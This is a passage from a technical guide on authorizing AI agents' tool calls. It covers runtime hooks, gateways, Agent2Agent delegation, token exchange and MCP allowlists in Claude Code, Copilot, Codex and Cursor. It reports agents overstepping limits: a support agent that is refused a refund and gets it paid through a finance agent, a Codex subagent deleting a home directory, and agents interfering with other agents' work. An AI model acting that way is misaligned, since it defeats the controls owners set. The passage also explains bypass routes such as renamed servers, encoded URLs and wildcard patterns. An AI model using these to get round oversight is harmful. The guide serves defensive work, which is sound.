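- when the agent loads one

The other five decide whether an action may go ahead:

- when the model's tool call is ready to run
- before a shell command
- before a file write outside a scratch area
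- before a change to the schedule
- before an outgoing message or network connection

The rule for an action α is:

$$\text{Allow}(\alpha) \iff \text{kind}(\alpha) \in C \;\land\; wf(\alpha) \;\land\; \big(\Pi_\alpha \subseteq T \;\lor\; \text{attest}(\alpha)\big)$$

*C* is a fixed list of action types, and the gate denies any type that isn't on it. The condition *wf* holds if the runtime can trace every input to the action. Π is the set of sources behind those inputs, and *T* is the set of sources the owner trusts. If any source in Π isn't in *T*, the action needs *attest*, the owner's approval for exactly this action. The approval is tied to a hash of the action's type, inputs, arguments and target, works only once, and has to arrive over a channel the model can't write to.

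For the shop, this would fix the problem with approvals that last an hour. A supervisor's approval of $400 for order A-2071 would cover only that refund. But unless the shop trusts its customers, even an $80 refund would need an approval, because the sources include everything in the model's context and a support conversation always contains a message from a customer. Maloyan and Namiot haven't yet measured how much useful work their rule would block.

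In principle, the design deals with the `resolve_complaint` problem. Approving a tool doesn't approve what its code does later, and an outgoing connection from inside the function has to pass the network hook as a separate action. Maloyan and Namiot prove that every action the gate lets through has either only trusted sources or a fresh approval. The proof rests on seven assumptions. The first is complete mediation, meaning that every read and write of the relevant data passes through one of the ten hooks, which is hard for in-process hooks to ensure.

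Maloyan and Namiot name the operations that escape:

- calls into native code through a foreign function interface (FFI), which lets a Python or JavaScript program run compiled code
- system calls that code makes directly to the operating system
- data kept in places that the hooks don't monitor
- environment variables that the runtime hasn't registered
- the state of browser plugins

If data from one of these places later contributes to an action at a gate, the gate finds no source for it and treats it as untrusted. This sensible default helps only when there is a later gate. For example, if native code opens its own connection to the payment processor, no hook runs. Maloyan and Namiot therefore call a sandbox around the whole process "mandatory".

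They have implemented five of the ten hooks, the ones needed to stop the scheduling attack, and tested them with stand-ins for the relevant OpenClaw functions. The hooks denied the attacker's job and allowed a harmless one. The network hook, which the refund example would need, has not been built.

### Moving the tool, the key or the process

The most thorough fix is to move the refund function to a separate server behind the gateway. The application keeps a short function with the same name, which sends the arguments to the gateway and returns the result. The shop can then apply its $100 rule and keep its log in one place, whichever framework each agent uses.

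Moving the function to its own server mostly takes engineering work. The shop has to deploy and maintain another service. The function can no longer use objects in the application's memory, such as an open database connection or the customer's session, so the application has to send any information the function needs from them with the call. The application also has to pass on the employee's identity, or the refund server will receive every request under one service account, as in Snap's first test. The extra network trip probably matters little for a refund, which already requires a network call to the payment processor, but it could matter for a function that an agent calls thousands of times a minute. The shop also has to remove the old code and the old key, or `resolve_complaint` will keep working as before.

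Another option is to leave the function where it is and take away only its credential. The process gets a short-lived token for an internal service that holds the real payment key, so a library that steals the token has less to gain. But this doesn't by itself enforce the limit. If the service adds the key to any request it receives, code in the process can still refund $400. The service also has to check the amount and the approval, which makes it a small gateway for one tool.

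The shop can also isolate the whole process in a container or virtual machine and restrict its outgoing connections, as described in the case on GitHub Agentic Workflows. These limits also apply to native code and direct system calls, which no framework hook can reach. Someone has to maintain the list of permitted destinations, and a new tool may fail until they update it. The security company Sophos says that most agent software now includes some kind of sandbox, but that users often have to switch it on.

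Isolating the agent in a container doesn't help much if the refund function and its key stay inside. The container has to allow connections to the payment processor for the function to work, and a connection for a $400 refund looks the same from outside as one for $40. Isolation works best after the shop has moved the refund tool out of the container. The container can then allow connections only to the gateway and the model, so code that skips the hook can't reach the payment processor directly.

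A function that formats a date or adds up an order has no credential and changes nothing outside the process, so the shop can leave it there. The functions to move first are those that spend money, send messages or change records in another system. A reviewer can find many of them by listing the keys the process holds and searching the code for functions that use them.

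## Handing a task to another agent through the Agent2Agent protocol

A company can move every refund function behind its gateway and still pay refunds that the gateway never checked, because one agent can ask another to do the work. The first agent describes a task in ordinary language, and the second carries it out with its own tools and credentials. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google published in April 2025, is an open standard for such requests. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) reports that the maintainers froze version 1.0 on March 12, 2026, and that the project joined the Agentic AI Foundation, which also hosts MCP, on August 17.

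### Cards, messages, tasks and artifacts

The agent that asks for work is the A2A client, and the agent that does it is the A2A server. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* defines four main objects:

- An agent card is a JSON file in which an agent lists its name, address, skills and login requirements. Clients usually look for it at `/.well-known/agent-card.json` on the agent's domain.
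- A message is one communication between the agents. Its parts can hold text, files or structured data.
- A task is a unit of work, with an identifier and a state such as "working" or "completed".
- An artifact is something the task produces, such as a document or an answer.

Suppose the shop's finance team runs an agent of its own. Adapted from an example in the specification, a request from the support agent could look like this:

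```http
POST /message:send HTTP/1.1
Host: finance-agent.shop.example
Content-Type: application/a2a+json
A2A-Version: 1.0
Authorization: Bearer <access token>

{
  "message": {
    "role": "ROLE_USER",
    "messageId": "msg-311",
    "parts": [{
      "text": "Order A-2071 arrived broken. Please return the customer's $400."
    }]
  }
}
```

By default, the finance agent answers when the task ends or needs something from the client:

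```json
{
  "task": {
    "id": "task-88",
    "contextId": "order-A-2071",
    "status": { "state": "TASK_STATE_COMPLETED" },
    "artifacts": [{
      "artifactId": "artifact-1",
      "name": "Refund confirmation",
      "parts": [{ "text": "The customer will receive $400." }]
    }]
  }
}
```

The finance agent must have called some tool in between, but by design, nothing in the exchange identifies it. Ghumare explains that A2A treats the other agent as opaque, so the client receives a card, a task identifier and a series of states, but no information about the agent's tools, memory or plan.

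Unlike an MCP call, an Agent2Agent request carries no tool name, and the receiving agent works out what to do from the message's text. AGNTCY, an open-source project that builds identity software for agents, points out in *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) that an agent's card can list skills and the permissions each one needs, but a request has no standard field for the skill the client wants. It concludes that a policy engine between two agents has no operation name to check.

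The client sends work to the address on the card, so an attacker can copy a trusted card and change only the address to divert that work. Agents can sign their cards, and Ghumare recommends in the second part of his guide that clients always verify the signature. A valid signature shows that nobody has altered the card since the holder of the key signed it, but the shop still has to decide whether it trusts that signer with refunds.

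### The $400 refund through a finance agent

Suppose the shop's gateway relays A2A messages as well as tool calls, and lets the support agent contact the finance agent. The finance agent calls its own refund tool through a second gateway, which allows it to refund up to $1,000.

1. The support agent calls `issue_refund` for $400. The first gateway refuses, because no supervisor has approved the refund.
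2. The support agent's model looks for another way to help the customer and finds refunds among the skills on the finance agent's card.
3. It sends the message above. The first gateway checks that the support agent may contact the finance agent, and forwards the message.
4. The finance agent's model reads the text and requests its own refund tool with an amount of 400.
5. The second gateway finds that the finance agent is the caller and that 400 is below 1,000, so it allows the call.
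6. The refund server instructs the payment processor, and the $400 leaves the account.

Both gateways worked as configured. The first gateway's log shows a refused refund followed by an ordinary message, and the second's shows a permitted refund by the finance agent. An auditor would have to match the order number across the two logs to connect these entries. If the finance agent's tools have no gateway, only the first log exists. If the support application contacts the finance agent directly, the first gateway doesn't receive the message either.

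This can happen without anyone tricking the support agent, because a model may respond to a refusal by trying another way to finish its task.

### Whose rules and whose credential apply

The effect of a handoff depends on who runs the second agent. The second agent can be a subagent that the support application starts, another agent in the same company, or one that an outside party runs.

| Question | Subagent in the same application | Second agent in the company | Outside party's agent |
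|---|---|---|---|
| How does the task reach it? | In memory, usually without A2A | An A2A request inside the company | An A2A request over the internet |
| Who sends the tool call? | The support application | The finance agent | The outside agent |
| Whose credential does it use? | Usually the main agent's | The finance agent's | The outside party's |
| Whose rules apply? | The support agent's | The finance team's | The outside party's |
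| Which component could refuse the refund? | A framework hook, the first gateway, the refund server or the payment processor | A relay that stops the message, the finance agent, its gateway, the refund server or the payment processor | A relay that stops the message, the outside party's controls or the payment processor |

A subagent is the easiest case for a gateway to handle. If it uses the application's MCP client, its calls go through the same gateway as the main agent's, and the gateway refuses the $400 refund whichever agent requests it. Problems arise when limits exist only in the conversation. *MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a July 2026 case in which a user asked OpenAI's Codex to clean up one project directory, and a subagent instead deleted most of the user's home directory. OpenAI traced the deletion to an agent with access to the full file system, which the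 user's request had never authorized.

By default, three common agent frameworks (LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen) don't limit the authority delegated to a subagent. Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) found this in *Delegation Without Trust* by running a scripted agent in LangGraph and inspecting the code of the other two. They describe the usual practice as giving the main agent one broad credential and passing it unchanged to subagents and tools.

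When the second agent also belongs to the shop, the finance team's rules and credentials apply instead of the support team's. The shop can still change both sets of rules to make them consistent, if someone notices that they need to be.

When the shop hands a task to an outside agent, it controls little beyond what it sends and what authority it has given the other party. For example, a payment company's agent might have standing permission to refund the shop's customers. The shop then has to set its $100 refund limit with the payment company, because that company owns the agent's tools and logs.

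### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy described the underlying problem in a 1988 paper, *The Confused Deputy*. A compiler on a commercial time-sharing system had permission to write to a system directory, which held its usage statistics and the company's billing file. Users could tell the compiler where to put its debugging output, and one of them gave the name of the billing file. The operating system let the compiler overwrite the bills because the compiler had permission to write there, even though the user had no right to touch that file. The compiler was the deputy, a program with more authority acting for someone with less, and it had no way to specify which of its permissions it was using for whom.

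*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) states the condition for agents. If *R* is the set of permitted pairs of a subject and a resource, an agent acts as a confused deputy when it accesses a target for a user and

$$(s_{user}, s_{target}) \notin R \quad \text{but} \quad (s_{agent}, s_{target}) \in R$$

In the refund example, the target is a refund above $100. The finance agent is the deputy because it can issue one without approval, while the support employee can't. The second gateway makes the same mistake as the operating system when it checks only the finance agent's permission.

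The problem is worse for agents than it was for the compiler, which at least received the file name in a defined place. An agent may find a harmful request inside an email or a document. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes such a case. A user asks an agent to summarize invoices, one message contains a payment request, and the agent passes the request to a finance subagent without mentioning that the user authorized only reading. The payment tool receives a valid credential, so it makes the payment.

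The receiving model is also unlikely to object. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that developers generally don't train models to check the authority of whoever prompts them. A2A probably doesn't help, because the client's message has the role "user" even if another agent wrote it.

### How often authority leaks in experiments

Xu and colleagues tested whether limits on agents' actions still hold after a handoff when nobody is attacking the system. They wrote 600 office tasks in which the user asks for preparatory work and reserves certain actions. In one, the agents may validate vendor payments and draft a batch, but may not issue any payment before the user approves. The agents have tools for both the permitted and the reserved actions, and each task reserves about three actions on average. The researchers ran the tasks with a single agent, with supervisors that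 pass work down to subagents, and with networks of equal peers.

A single agent took a forbidden action in at most 1% of tasks. The rate was 2.7% with one level of supervisors and 19.8% with three. Peer networks stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% but completed only about 86% of tasks, compared with 97% for the supervisor hierarchies. Deeper hierarchies also had more agents and more handoffs, so the experiment can't show that depth alone caused the increase. The rate also depended on which models filled each role, at 12.5% for a strong lead agent with weaker subagents and 0.6% for an all-strong team.

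Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, built a simulation closer to the finance agent. A requester asks a relay agent for information, and the relay asks a specialist agent that has access to restricted records. An authorization list states which fields the requester may receive. Across ten models and three business areas, restricted information reached the requester in 70 of 90 runs. The specialist had a channel for asking what the requester was allowed to see but never used it for that. The relay forwarded 70 of the specialist's 73 disclosures, so it added little protection.

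The models did show some judgement. In the human resources runs, the requester never received anyone's pay but received performance ratings in 21 of 30. A company therefore can't rely on a model to identify sensitive fields on its own. These experiments measured leaked information, so the rate for payments could be quite different.

Kanchi (2026), in *Permitted but Unauthorized*, studied agents that share a system without handing each other tasks. Each agent managed its own release pipeline or security incident, but its permissions also covered the other agent's. In the main experiment, no agent interfered with the other unless the prompt listed that action as an option. When the agents were competing and the prompt both listed the action and stated its benefit, Claude Sonnet 4.5 interfered in all 52 runs. Two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, refused in all 100 runs of the same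 kind. A newer model therefore lowers the risk, but the shop can't choose which model an outside party's agent uses.

### Carrying the user and the agents in the token

The second gateway could make a better decision if it knew for whom the finance agent was working. OAuth token exchange, which the standard RFC 8693 defines, can supply this. A program sends an authorization server the token it received and asks for a new one addressed to the next service. The new token can keep the original user as its subject and list the agents in an actor claim, `act`. For the refund, its main contents might be:

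```json
{
  "sub": "dana@shop.example",
  "aud": "https://finance-gateway.shop.example",
  "scope": "refunds:issue",
  "act": {
    "sub": "finance-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "support-agent" }
  }
}
```

The finance agent is acting now, it got the task from the support agent, and both are working for Dana, a support employee. The shop would produce this token in two exchanges:

1. The support agent exchanges Dana's token for one addressed to the finance agent, and sends it with the A2A message.
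2. The finance agent exchanges that token for one addressed to the second gateway. The authorization server records the finance agent as the current actor and moves the support agent one level down.
3. The second gateway reads Dana's name, finds that her refunds above $100 need approval, and holds the call for a supervisor.

The gateway in step 3 has to apply both Dana's limit and the finance agent's, much as Snap's gateway checks both the person and the agent. Under RFC 8693, access decisions may use the subject and the current actor, but earlier actors are for information only. The shop can therefore log that the support agent started the refund, but it shouldn't base an access rule on that.

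For token exchange to work, the finance agent has to keep each incoming token with the right task, exchange it, and use the new token for every tool call in that task. The agent must also have no payment key or service account of its own, or it could pay without Dana's name reaching the gateway.

A2A doesn't require any of this. It leaves identity to ordinary web security and authorization rules to each server. *Agent-to-Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and Rosomakho, 2026) proposes building the missing framework from OAuth and existing standards for identifying workloads, without a new protocol.

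If the other agent belongs to an outside party, that party's authorization server also has to accept the shop's identities. According to AGNTCY, someone today normally has to register a client with that server and exchange a secret, once for each partner and each agent. A draft standard would let the server fetch the client's details from a web address instead.

The evidence that this works is encouraging but limited. Ma and colleagues changed their simulation to send the requester's permissions along with the delegated request. In all 20 new runs, which used only one model setup, the agents answered the request and no restricted information reached the requester.

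### Passing on less authority at each step

A token that names Dana doesn't limit what the finance agent may do for her. If Dana can look up every order and refund any of them, the finance agent could do the same while handling one broken appliance. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) distinguishes full delegation, in which the agent can do everything the delegator can, from scoped delegation, in which it gets a subset of the delegator's actions or resources. Applied to every handoff, the rule for the authority *A* at step *n* is

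$$A_{n+1} \subseteq A_n$$

Dana might let the support agent refund up to $100 on today's orders. The support agent could then let the finance agent refund up to $100 on order A-2071, but it couldn't authorize a $400 refund, because it was never allowed to refund that much itself. The finance agent's own $1,000 limit wouldn't apply to this task.

Token exchange can issue a narrower token at each step, but only if the authorization server enforces the narrowing. Macaroons, a kind of token that Google researchers introduced in 2014, build it into the token. The issuer signs an identifier with a secret key *k*, and each holder can add a restriction *c*, called a caveat, by computing a new signature from the old one:

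$$s_0 = \text{HMAC}(k, \text{id}), \qquad s_{i+1} = \text{HMAC}(s_i, c_{i+1})$$

HMAC is a function that is easy to compute and infeasible to reverse. The support agent adds the caveat "amount at most 100" and passes on only the latest signature. The finance agent can add further caveats, but it can't remove this one without the earlier signature. The refund server either sends the token to the issuer to be checked or checks it itself using *k*, and rejects any call that breaks a caveat.

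Dantuluri and Sundi built a broker that combines these ideas. At each handoff, it issues a narrower, short-lived token tied to the receiving agent's identity, and it checks every tool call. In a simulation of 2,000 random scenarios with 8,100 possible actions, a compromised subagent could reach all 8,100 with the main agent's credential and an average of 1.5 with the broker's token. This result follows almost directly from the design, since the subagent's token covered only its task and the simulation sent every call through the broker. Both researchers work for VotalAI, which sells a related product.

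Narrowing permissions at each handoff can block necessary calls when a model or a program has to decide what the next agent will need. Xu and colleagues tested a defence that passes a narrower policy to each successive agent. It blocked up to 54.5% of the calls that the tasks required and lowered task completion by up to 36.3 percentage points. Their other defence checked each pending call against the user's original request. It reduced forbidden actions with every model setup, and task completion fell by only 1.6 percentage points overall.

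The shop can't rely on the better-scoring defence alone. In those tests the user set the limits, so the original request contained them. Dana's request is to refund $400, so a check against it would allow the refund. The $100 rule is the company's, and the company has to enforce it at the refund tool. That defence also requires the second agent's system to receive the original request unaltered, and a company may not want to send a customer's conversation to an outside party.

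Limiting each agent to a subset of permissions doesn't prevent several small grants from adding up. Ma and colleagues also simulated five service agents that could each compensate the same customer within their own limits. Together, the agents exceeded the company's cap in 47 of 60 runs. The system in *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) passes budgets as well as permissions from one agent to the next, and checks each request against what the agents have already done. The checks took 0.24 milliseconds or less in 99% of cases. But in tests on a standard set of tasks with agents under attack, the agents' usefulness fell by 8.6 percentage points in one setting and 13.9 in the other with the checks in place.

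All of these schemes need the second agent's tools to verify the narrower token and reject anything else.

### Gateways that relay A2A

Some gateways, including agentgateway and ContextForge, carry A2A traffic as well as MCP. Such a gateway can authenticate the calling agent, allow only approved pairs of agents to exchange messages, and log each message with its task identifier. It could block all requests from the support agent to the finance agent, but that would stop every legitimate request as well as the $400 refund.

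The gateway also has to determine on whose behalf a message was sent. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* notes that the network caller may be a coordinating service acting for someone else. Without a token that names Dana, the gateway can apply only the support agent's permissions.

The gateway can't reliably get the amount from the message text. "Please return the customer's $400" states it, but "please settle order A-2071 in full" leads to the same payment without stating it. A second model could judge the text, but it would sometimes be wrong. The shop could instead require a structured part with an amount field, but the finance agent might still act on the text next to it.

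AGNTCY proposes an A2A extension in which the client declares the skill, actions and resources it wants. A gateway or the receiving agent could check these against its rules before any work starts. The declaration may only narrow what the client could already do, because otherwise an agent could gain authority by claiming it. The receiving agent has to compare the declaration with the work it is about to do, and refuse or ask for approval if they differ. Nobody has registered such an extension yet.

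A2A has a standard way to ask for approval. The finance agent can put the task into the state `TASK_STATE_AUTH_REQUIRED` and explain what it needs. If the support agent is itself working on a task for another agent, it can pause that task too, so the request for approval travels up the chain until it reaches a person. For the refund, the finance agent would pause, the supervisor would approve $400 for order A-2071, and the finance agent would continue.

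The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* recommends sending the credential that represents an approval outside the A2A conversation, partly because every agent along the way could otherwise read it. A message saying that the supervisor has agreed is weak evidence of approval. In another of Ma and colleagues' simulations, agents passed notes about a discount from one role to the next, and in 38 of 150 runs the final email to the customer misstated whether the company had approved the discount or submitted it for approval.

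The protocol doesn't define how much an approval covers or how long it lasts. According to AGNTCY, the working draft forbids agents from treating the paused state as permission or assuming that one approval covers later messages in the same task. The shop therefore has to define the approval's scope, and the second gateway has to check it. One option is a single-use approval, as in Maloyan and Namiot's design.

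Relaying the message and checking the resulting tool call are separate jobs, even if one product does both. The finance agent's refund tool still needs its own gateway, with a rule that accounts for Dana's limit. The shop should also carry the A2A task identifier into the finance agent's tool calls. Ghumare describes the current gap, where each layer keeps separate records when a request crosses from A2A into MCP calls behind another gateway. An outside party would also have to agree to share its half of the record.

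## Client policy in Claude Code and GitHub Copilot

Several of the bypass paths above begin when an agent application on an employee's laptop finds an entry for a server other than the gateway and loads that server. An administrator can stop the application from loading such servers by installing a managed client policy, a group of settings that controls which tool servers the application may load.

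Without a policy, anyone who runs Claude Code can connect it to any MCP server, according to Anthropic's *Control MCP server access for your organization*. Administrators can restrict this with a file that fixes the set of servers, or with lists that filter the servers people add.

### A fixed set of servers

The file is called `managed-mcp.json`. If the shop wants Claude Code to use only the gateway, the file could contain this:

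```json
{
  "mcpServers": {
    "tool-gateway": {
      "type": "http",
      "url": "https://tool-gateway.shop.example/mcp"
    }
  }
}
```

Claude Code then ignores servers from the employee's own settings, from project files and from plugins. The old `node refund-server.js` entry stops loading from her next session. If she tries to add a server, she gets an error message that the company's configuration has exclusive control. If she passes one on the command line, Claude Code exits at startup. A file with an empty server list turns MCP off almost completely.

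The file has to be in a system directory, such as `/etc/claude-code/` on Linux, and installing it takes administrator rights. Companies usually install it with device management software such as Jamf or Microsoft Intune, which configures laptops remotely. Anthropic's web console can't deliver the file. Anyone who uses the laptop can read the file, so the shop must not put the payment key or a shared token in it. Employees can instead log in to the gateway individually through OAuth.

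Anthropic suggests two checks on a managed laptop. The command `claude mcp list` should show only the company's servers, and adding a made-up server should fail before Claude Code contacts any address. If the employee's own servers still appear in the list, Claude Code isn't reading the file.

### An allowlist that users can't extend

If a fixed file is too rigid because developers need different tools, a company can instead publish an allowlist, `allowedMcpServers`, and let developers add the approved servers they want. A denylist, `deniedMcpServers`, blocks servers even if they match the allowlist.

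By default, Claude Code merges the allowlists from every level of settings, including the employee's own file, so she could approve the local refund server herself. The setting `allowManagedMcpServersOnly` prevents this by making only the administrator's allowlist count. Denylists always merge, so an employee can block more servers but can't unblock any. If nobody sets an allowlist, every server that passes the denylist loads.

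| Control | What it does | How it reaches a laptop |
|---|---|---|
| `managed-mcp.json` | Fixes the set of servers | A file in a system directory |
| Allowlist, denylist and `allowManagedMcpServersOnly` | Filter the servers that people add | Anthropic's console, a device management profile or a `managed-settings.json` file |
| `managedMcpServers` | Gives everyone certain remote servers in addition to their own | The same three channels |

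The console is the easiest channel because the administrator doesn't have to configure any laptops. Claude Code fetches the console's settings at startup and checks for changes every hour. On a first launch, a session can open before the settings arrive. According to Anthropic, if the first fetch fails, Claude Code continues without them by default. An administrator can set `forceRemoteSettingsRefresh` to make it exit instead, but this only works on the first launch if the setting is already on the laptop.

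If a company uses a model proxy, Claude Code may not receive the policy set in the console. According to Anthropic's *Deploy managed settings*, Claude Code doesn't fetch these settings when its model requests go to another provider or to a custom address, though an Anthropic gateway product can deliver settings itself. A company that routes Claude Code through its own proxy by changing that address has to install the policy on each laptop.

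Policies on laptops have the opposite gap, because Claude Code sessions that run in Anthropic's cloud can't read a file on the employee's machine and need the console's policy. A company that uses both local and cloud sessions should put the same lists in the console and on its laptops. Since version 2.1.273, Claude Code applies `allowManagedMcpServersOnly` if any administrator-controlled source sets it, and takes the allowlist from the highest-ranked source that has one. The console ranks first, then device management, then the file.

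### Four servers and one allowlist

Suppose the shop's developers need the gateway and one local server, which runs a project's tests and so has to be on the laptop. The shop deploys this policy:

```json
{
  "allowManagedMcpServersOnly": true,
  "allowedMcpServers": [
    { "serverUrl": "https://tool-gateway.shop.example/*" },
    { "serverCommand": ["node", "/opt/shop/test-runner.js"] }
  ]
}
```

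An employee then tries to use four servers. The last is the old local refund server, which she has added as `test-runner`, the name everyone at the shop uses for the approved server.

| Server | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The gateway, at `https://tool-gateway.shop.example/mcp` | Loads | The address matches the first entry. |
| The ticketing service, at `https://mcp.tickets.example/mcp` | Doesn't load | The address matches no entry. |
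| `node /opt/shop/test-runner.js --verbose` | Doesn't load | The approved command has no `--verbose` argument. |
| `node refund-server.js`, named `test-runner` | Doesn't load | The command matches no entry, and the name doesn't count. |

Claude Code compares a local server's command with the list of approved commands, argument by argument and in order. Adding even a harmless option to the third server's command blocks that server, so the developers need to know the exact approved command.

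An allowlist can also identify servers by name, but users choose the names, so Anthropic calls a name entry "not a security control". Claude Code accepts a local server by name only if the allowlist has no command entries, and a remote server by name only if the allowlist has no URL entries.

If the shop had replaced its command entry with `{ "serverName": "test-runner" }`, the URL entry would still block the ticketing service under any name. But without a command entry in the list, any local program, including the refund server, would load if it were named `test-runner`. Names are equally weak in a denylist, where renaming a server unblocks it.

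Command entries have limits too, because Claude Code compares the command's text and doesn't inspect the program. Employees who can edit `/opt/shop/test-runner.js` can change what the approved command does. An entry without a full path, such as `node server.js`, approves whichever file of that name is in the working directory. Claude Code also ignores the server's environment variables when it compares commands, and Anthropic notes that some of these change what `node` loads at startup. The shop should therefore keep approved scripts where only administrators can write. It can also define the server in `managed-mcp.json`, which fixes the variables' values.

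URL entries can be too broad. If the shop approved `https://*.shop.example/*` to cover all its internal servers, the pattern would match the official refund server's own address, and Claude Code could connect to it directly. The shop's entry for the gateway avoids this by giving the full hostname.

A pattern with a complete hostname and no port covers only the standard port. A denylist entry for `https://refunds.shop.example/*` therefore wouldn't block the same server on port 8443, but `*://refunds.shop.example:*/*` would, because it covers every port and scheme. Leaving out a nonstandard port in an allowlist blocks a server that should load, so someone will soon report the mistake.

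### Servers that load without an allowlist entry

Some servers skip the allowlist. An administrator has to control them in other ways:

| Server | What controls it |
|---|---|
| Built-in servers, such as Claude in Chrome and the link to a running code editor | The denylist |
| Connectors that Claude's desktop app delivers to its local and SSH sessions | The organization's settings on claude.ai |
| Servers that the company provides through `managedMcpServers` or `managed-mcp.json` | The denylist, and the choice of who may edit those settings |
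| The Slack tools of a Claude Tag session | The denylist |
| Other in-process servers | Control over which applications employees install |

Claude in Chrome is a server that lets Claude operate a web browser. If the company has deployed `managed-mcp.json`, Claude Code blocks that server in terminal sessions unless an administrator turns on a separate setting on the laptop.

Connectors are an exception because the controls that apply to them depend on how they reach the session. In a terminal, Claude Code fetches the employee's claude.ai connectors itself. The allowlist and denylist then apply, and `managed-mcp.json` suppresses the connectors by default. In the desktop app, the same connectors arrive as in-process servers, which none of these controls affect. The shop's policy could therefore block the ticketing connector in an employee's terminal but leave it working in her desktop app.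 To block it in both, the administrator would also have to restrict it on claude.ai.

Company-provided servers skip the allowlist because an administrator has already chosen them. However, Claude Code still checks a server in `managed-mcp.json` if its command, arguments, address or headers contain a variable filled in from the user's environment, because the user can influence that value.

Before version 2.1.259, Claude Code required every server in `managed-mcp.json` to pass the allowlist, if there was one. Some companies may have relied on this to keep certain servers in the file switched off. According to Anthropic, those servers can start loading without notice when a user upgrades, unless the administrator adds them to the denylist. An administrator should therefore repeat a test like the one with the four servers after an upgrade.

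When a new policy blocks a server that employees already use, the server disappears from their list without a warning. They will probably assume that something is broken and look for another way to do the job. Anthropic advises administrators to tell people in advance which servers a new policy will block.

### GitHub Copilot's lists

GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, has used the same two setting names, `allowedMcpServers` and `deniedMcpServers`, since August 2026. GitHub's *MCP allowlists in enterprise managed settings* announced the lists as generally available. An enterprise owner writes them into a file in the `.github-private` repository, and Copilot clients pick up changes within about an hour. Companies can also deliver the settings through device management or as a file on each machine.

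Copilot's entries work much as they do in Claude Code. A URL entry can contain wildcards, a command entry must match exactly, and GitHub describes names as only a convenience. Copilot also converts addresses to a standard form before comparing them. Otherwise, somebody could get a forbidden address past the denylist by spelling it differently. GitHub's *Enterprise managed settings* gives the example of `%65vil`, an encoded spelling of "evil".

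Copilot and Claude Code combine lists from several sources differently. If *A*<sub>i</sub> is the set of servers that source *i* allows and *D*<sub>i</sub> the set it blocks, Copilot permits

$$\bigcap_i A_i \setminus \bigcup_i D_i$$

while Claude Code without `allowManagedMcpServersOnly` permits

$$\bigcup_i A_i \setminus \bigcup_i D_i$$

Copilot loads a server only if it is on every allowlist. If one list allows the gateway and the ticketing service and another allows only the gateway, only the gateway loads. So an employee can't approve the refund server by adding a list of her own, and Copilot doesn't need an equivalent of `allowManagedMcpServersOnly`.

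Copilot also lets teams have their own lists if the enterprise owner marks a setting as "overridable". Someone in several teams gets the least restrictive team value for each setting, according to GitHub (2026). The shop should not mark its MCP lists as overridable if the gateway is meant to be the only route for everyone.

GitHub says the policies fail closed, so Copilot blocks servers when a configuration is malformed or Copilot can't verify it. But GitHub's *Configuring enterprise-managed settings* warns that with file-based delivery, a machine that never received the file has no restrictions from the policy. As in Claude Code, an administrator can set `forceRemoteSettingsRefresh` to require a fresh copy of the settings at startup. Visual Studio Code then blocks Copilot's features until it has one.

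At launch, the lists worked in the Copilot app, the Copilot command-line program and Visual Studio Code. They also apply to some of Copilot's cloud sessions, but not to servers that a repository defines in a custom agent profile. For those servers, GitHub recommends using the cloud agent's firewall to block the domains they need. The denylist can't block Copilot's built-in GitHub server, so a company can't use these lists to force all GitHub calls through its gateway.

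Copilot's managed settings can also require local MCP servers to run in a sandbox. The shop could approve the test runner and still keep it away from the employee's SSH keys. If the policy also sets `failIfUnavailable`, Copilot stops working when it can't set up the sandbox, instead of running the server without one.

### The older registry-only mode

Copilot had a different kind of allowlist before this one. A company could publish a registry, a catalogue of approved MCP servers, and turn on a policy called "Registry only". GitHub's *Internal MCP registry and allowlist controls for VS Code Insiders* (2025), which presented the allowlist for a test version of Visual Studio Code, stated that the policy would prevent the use of any server outside the registry.

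GitHub now describes the protection as much weaker. According to GitHub's *MCP private registry enforcement*, Copilot compares only a server's name or ID with the registry, and users can get around this check by editing their configuration files. The shop has the same problem here as with `test-runner`, because Copilot can't distinguish a local refund server from an approved server with the same ID.

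The registry mode is still a public preview, and GitHub's *MCP server usage in your company* lists it as "not prioritized for development". However, an organization can apply it without involving the whole enterprise, and it supports Eclipse and Xcode, which the managed lists don't yet cover. A registry also helps developers find approved servers, which an allowlist doesn't do.

A company may have both a registry and a managed allowlist. Since version 1.145 of Visual Studio Code, the allowlist takes precedence, as Microsoft's *Manage AI settings in enterprise environments* explains:

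| Server | Result |
|---|---|
| On the managed allowlist but not in the registry | Loads, unless the denylist or another setting blocks it |
| In the registry but not on the managed allowlist | Doesn't load |

If an administrator deletes the allowlist, the editor goes back to the registry-only policy, but if the allowlist is left in place and empty, the editor blocks all servers. The precedence rule covers servers that the editor manages but not those that belong to the Agent Host, a separate process in which Visual Studio Code runs agent sessions. The shop therefore has to test the allowlist there too.

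The registry policy also depends on a successful download. If the editor has no saved copy and the first download fails, the policy restricts nothing. Microsoft recommends a device policy called `ChatMCP` for restrictions that must not depend on that download.

### OpenAI Codex and Cursor

OpenAI's Codex has a list of approved servers in a file called `requirements.toml`. An entry for the shop's gateway would be:

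```toml
[mcp_servers.tool-gateway]
identity = { url = "https://tool-gateway.shop.example/mcp" }
```

Codex enables a server only if both its name and its identity match an approved entry, according to OpenAI's *Managed configuration*. The identity is a URL for a remote server and a command for a local one, so renaming the refund server wouldn't get it approved. OpenAI's example for a local server names only a program, without arguments. Before approving `node`, the shop should test whether that entry would allow every script `node` can run.

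OpenAI can deliver the file from its cloud service, but only on a "best-effort" basis. If the download fails and Codex has no valid saved copy, it continues without the cloud policy. A copy in the laptop's system directory or in a macOS management profile would still apply. For each setting, Codex uses the value from the highest-ranked source that defines it, and the cloud ranks highest.

Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, lets administrators on its Enterprise plan set an MCP allowlist in a web dashboard. Cursor's *Model and Integration Management* explains that Cursor joins a local server's command and arguments into one string and compares it with patterns that may contain wildcards. Wildcards let one pattern match the same program in different directories on different laptops. But a pattern that ends in a wildcard accepts any further arguments, so the third server in the shop's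 test would load under `*node /opt/shop/test-runner.js*`.

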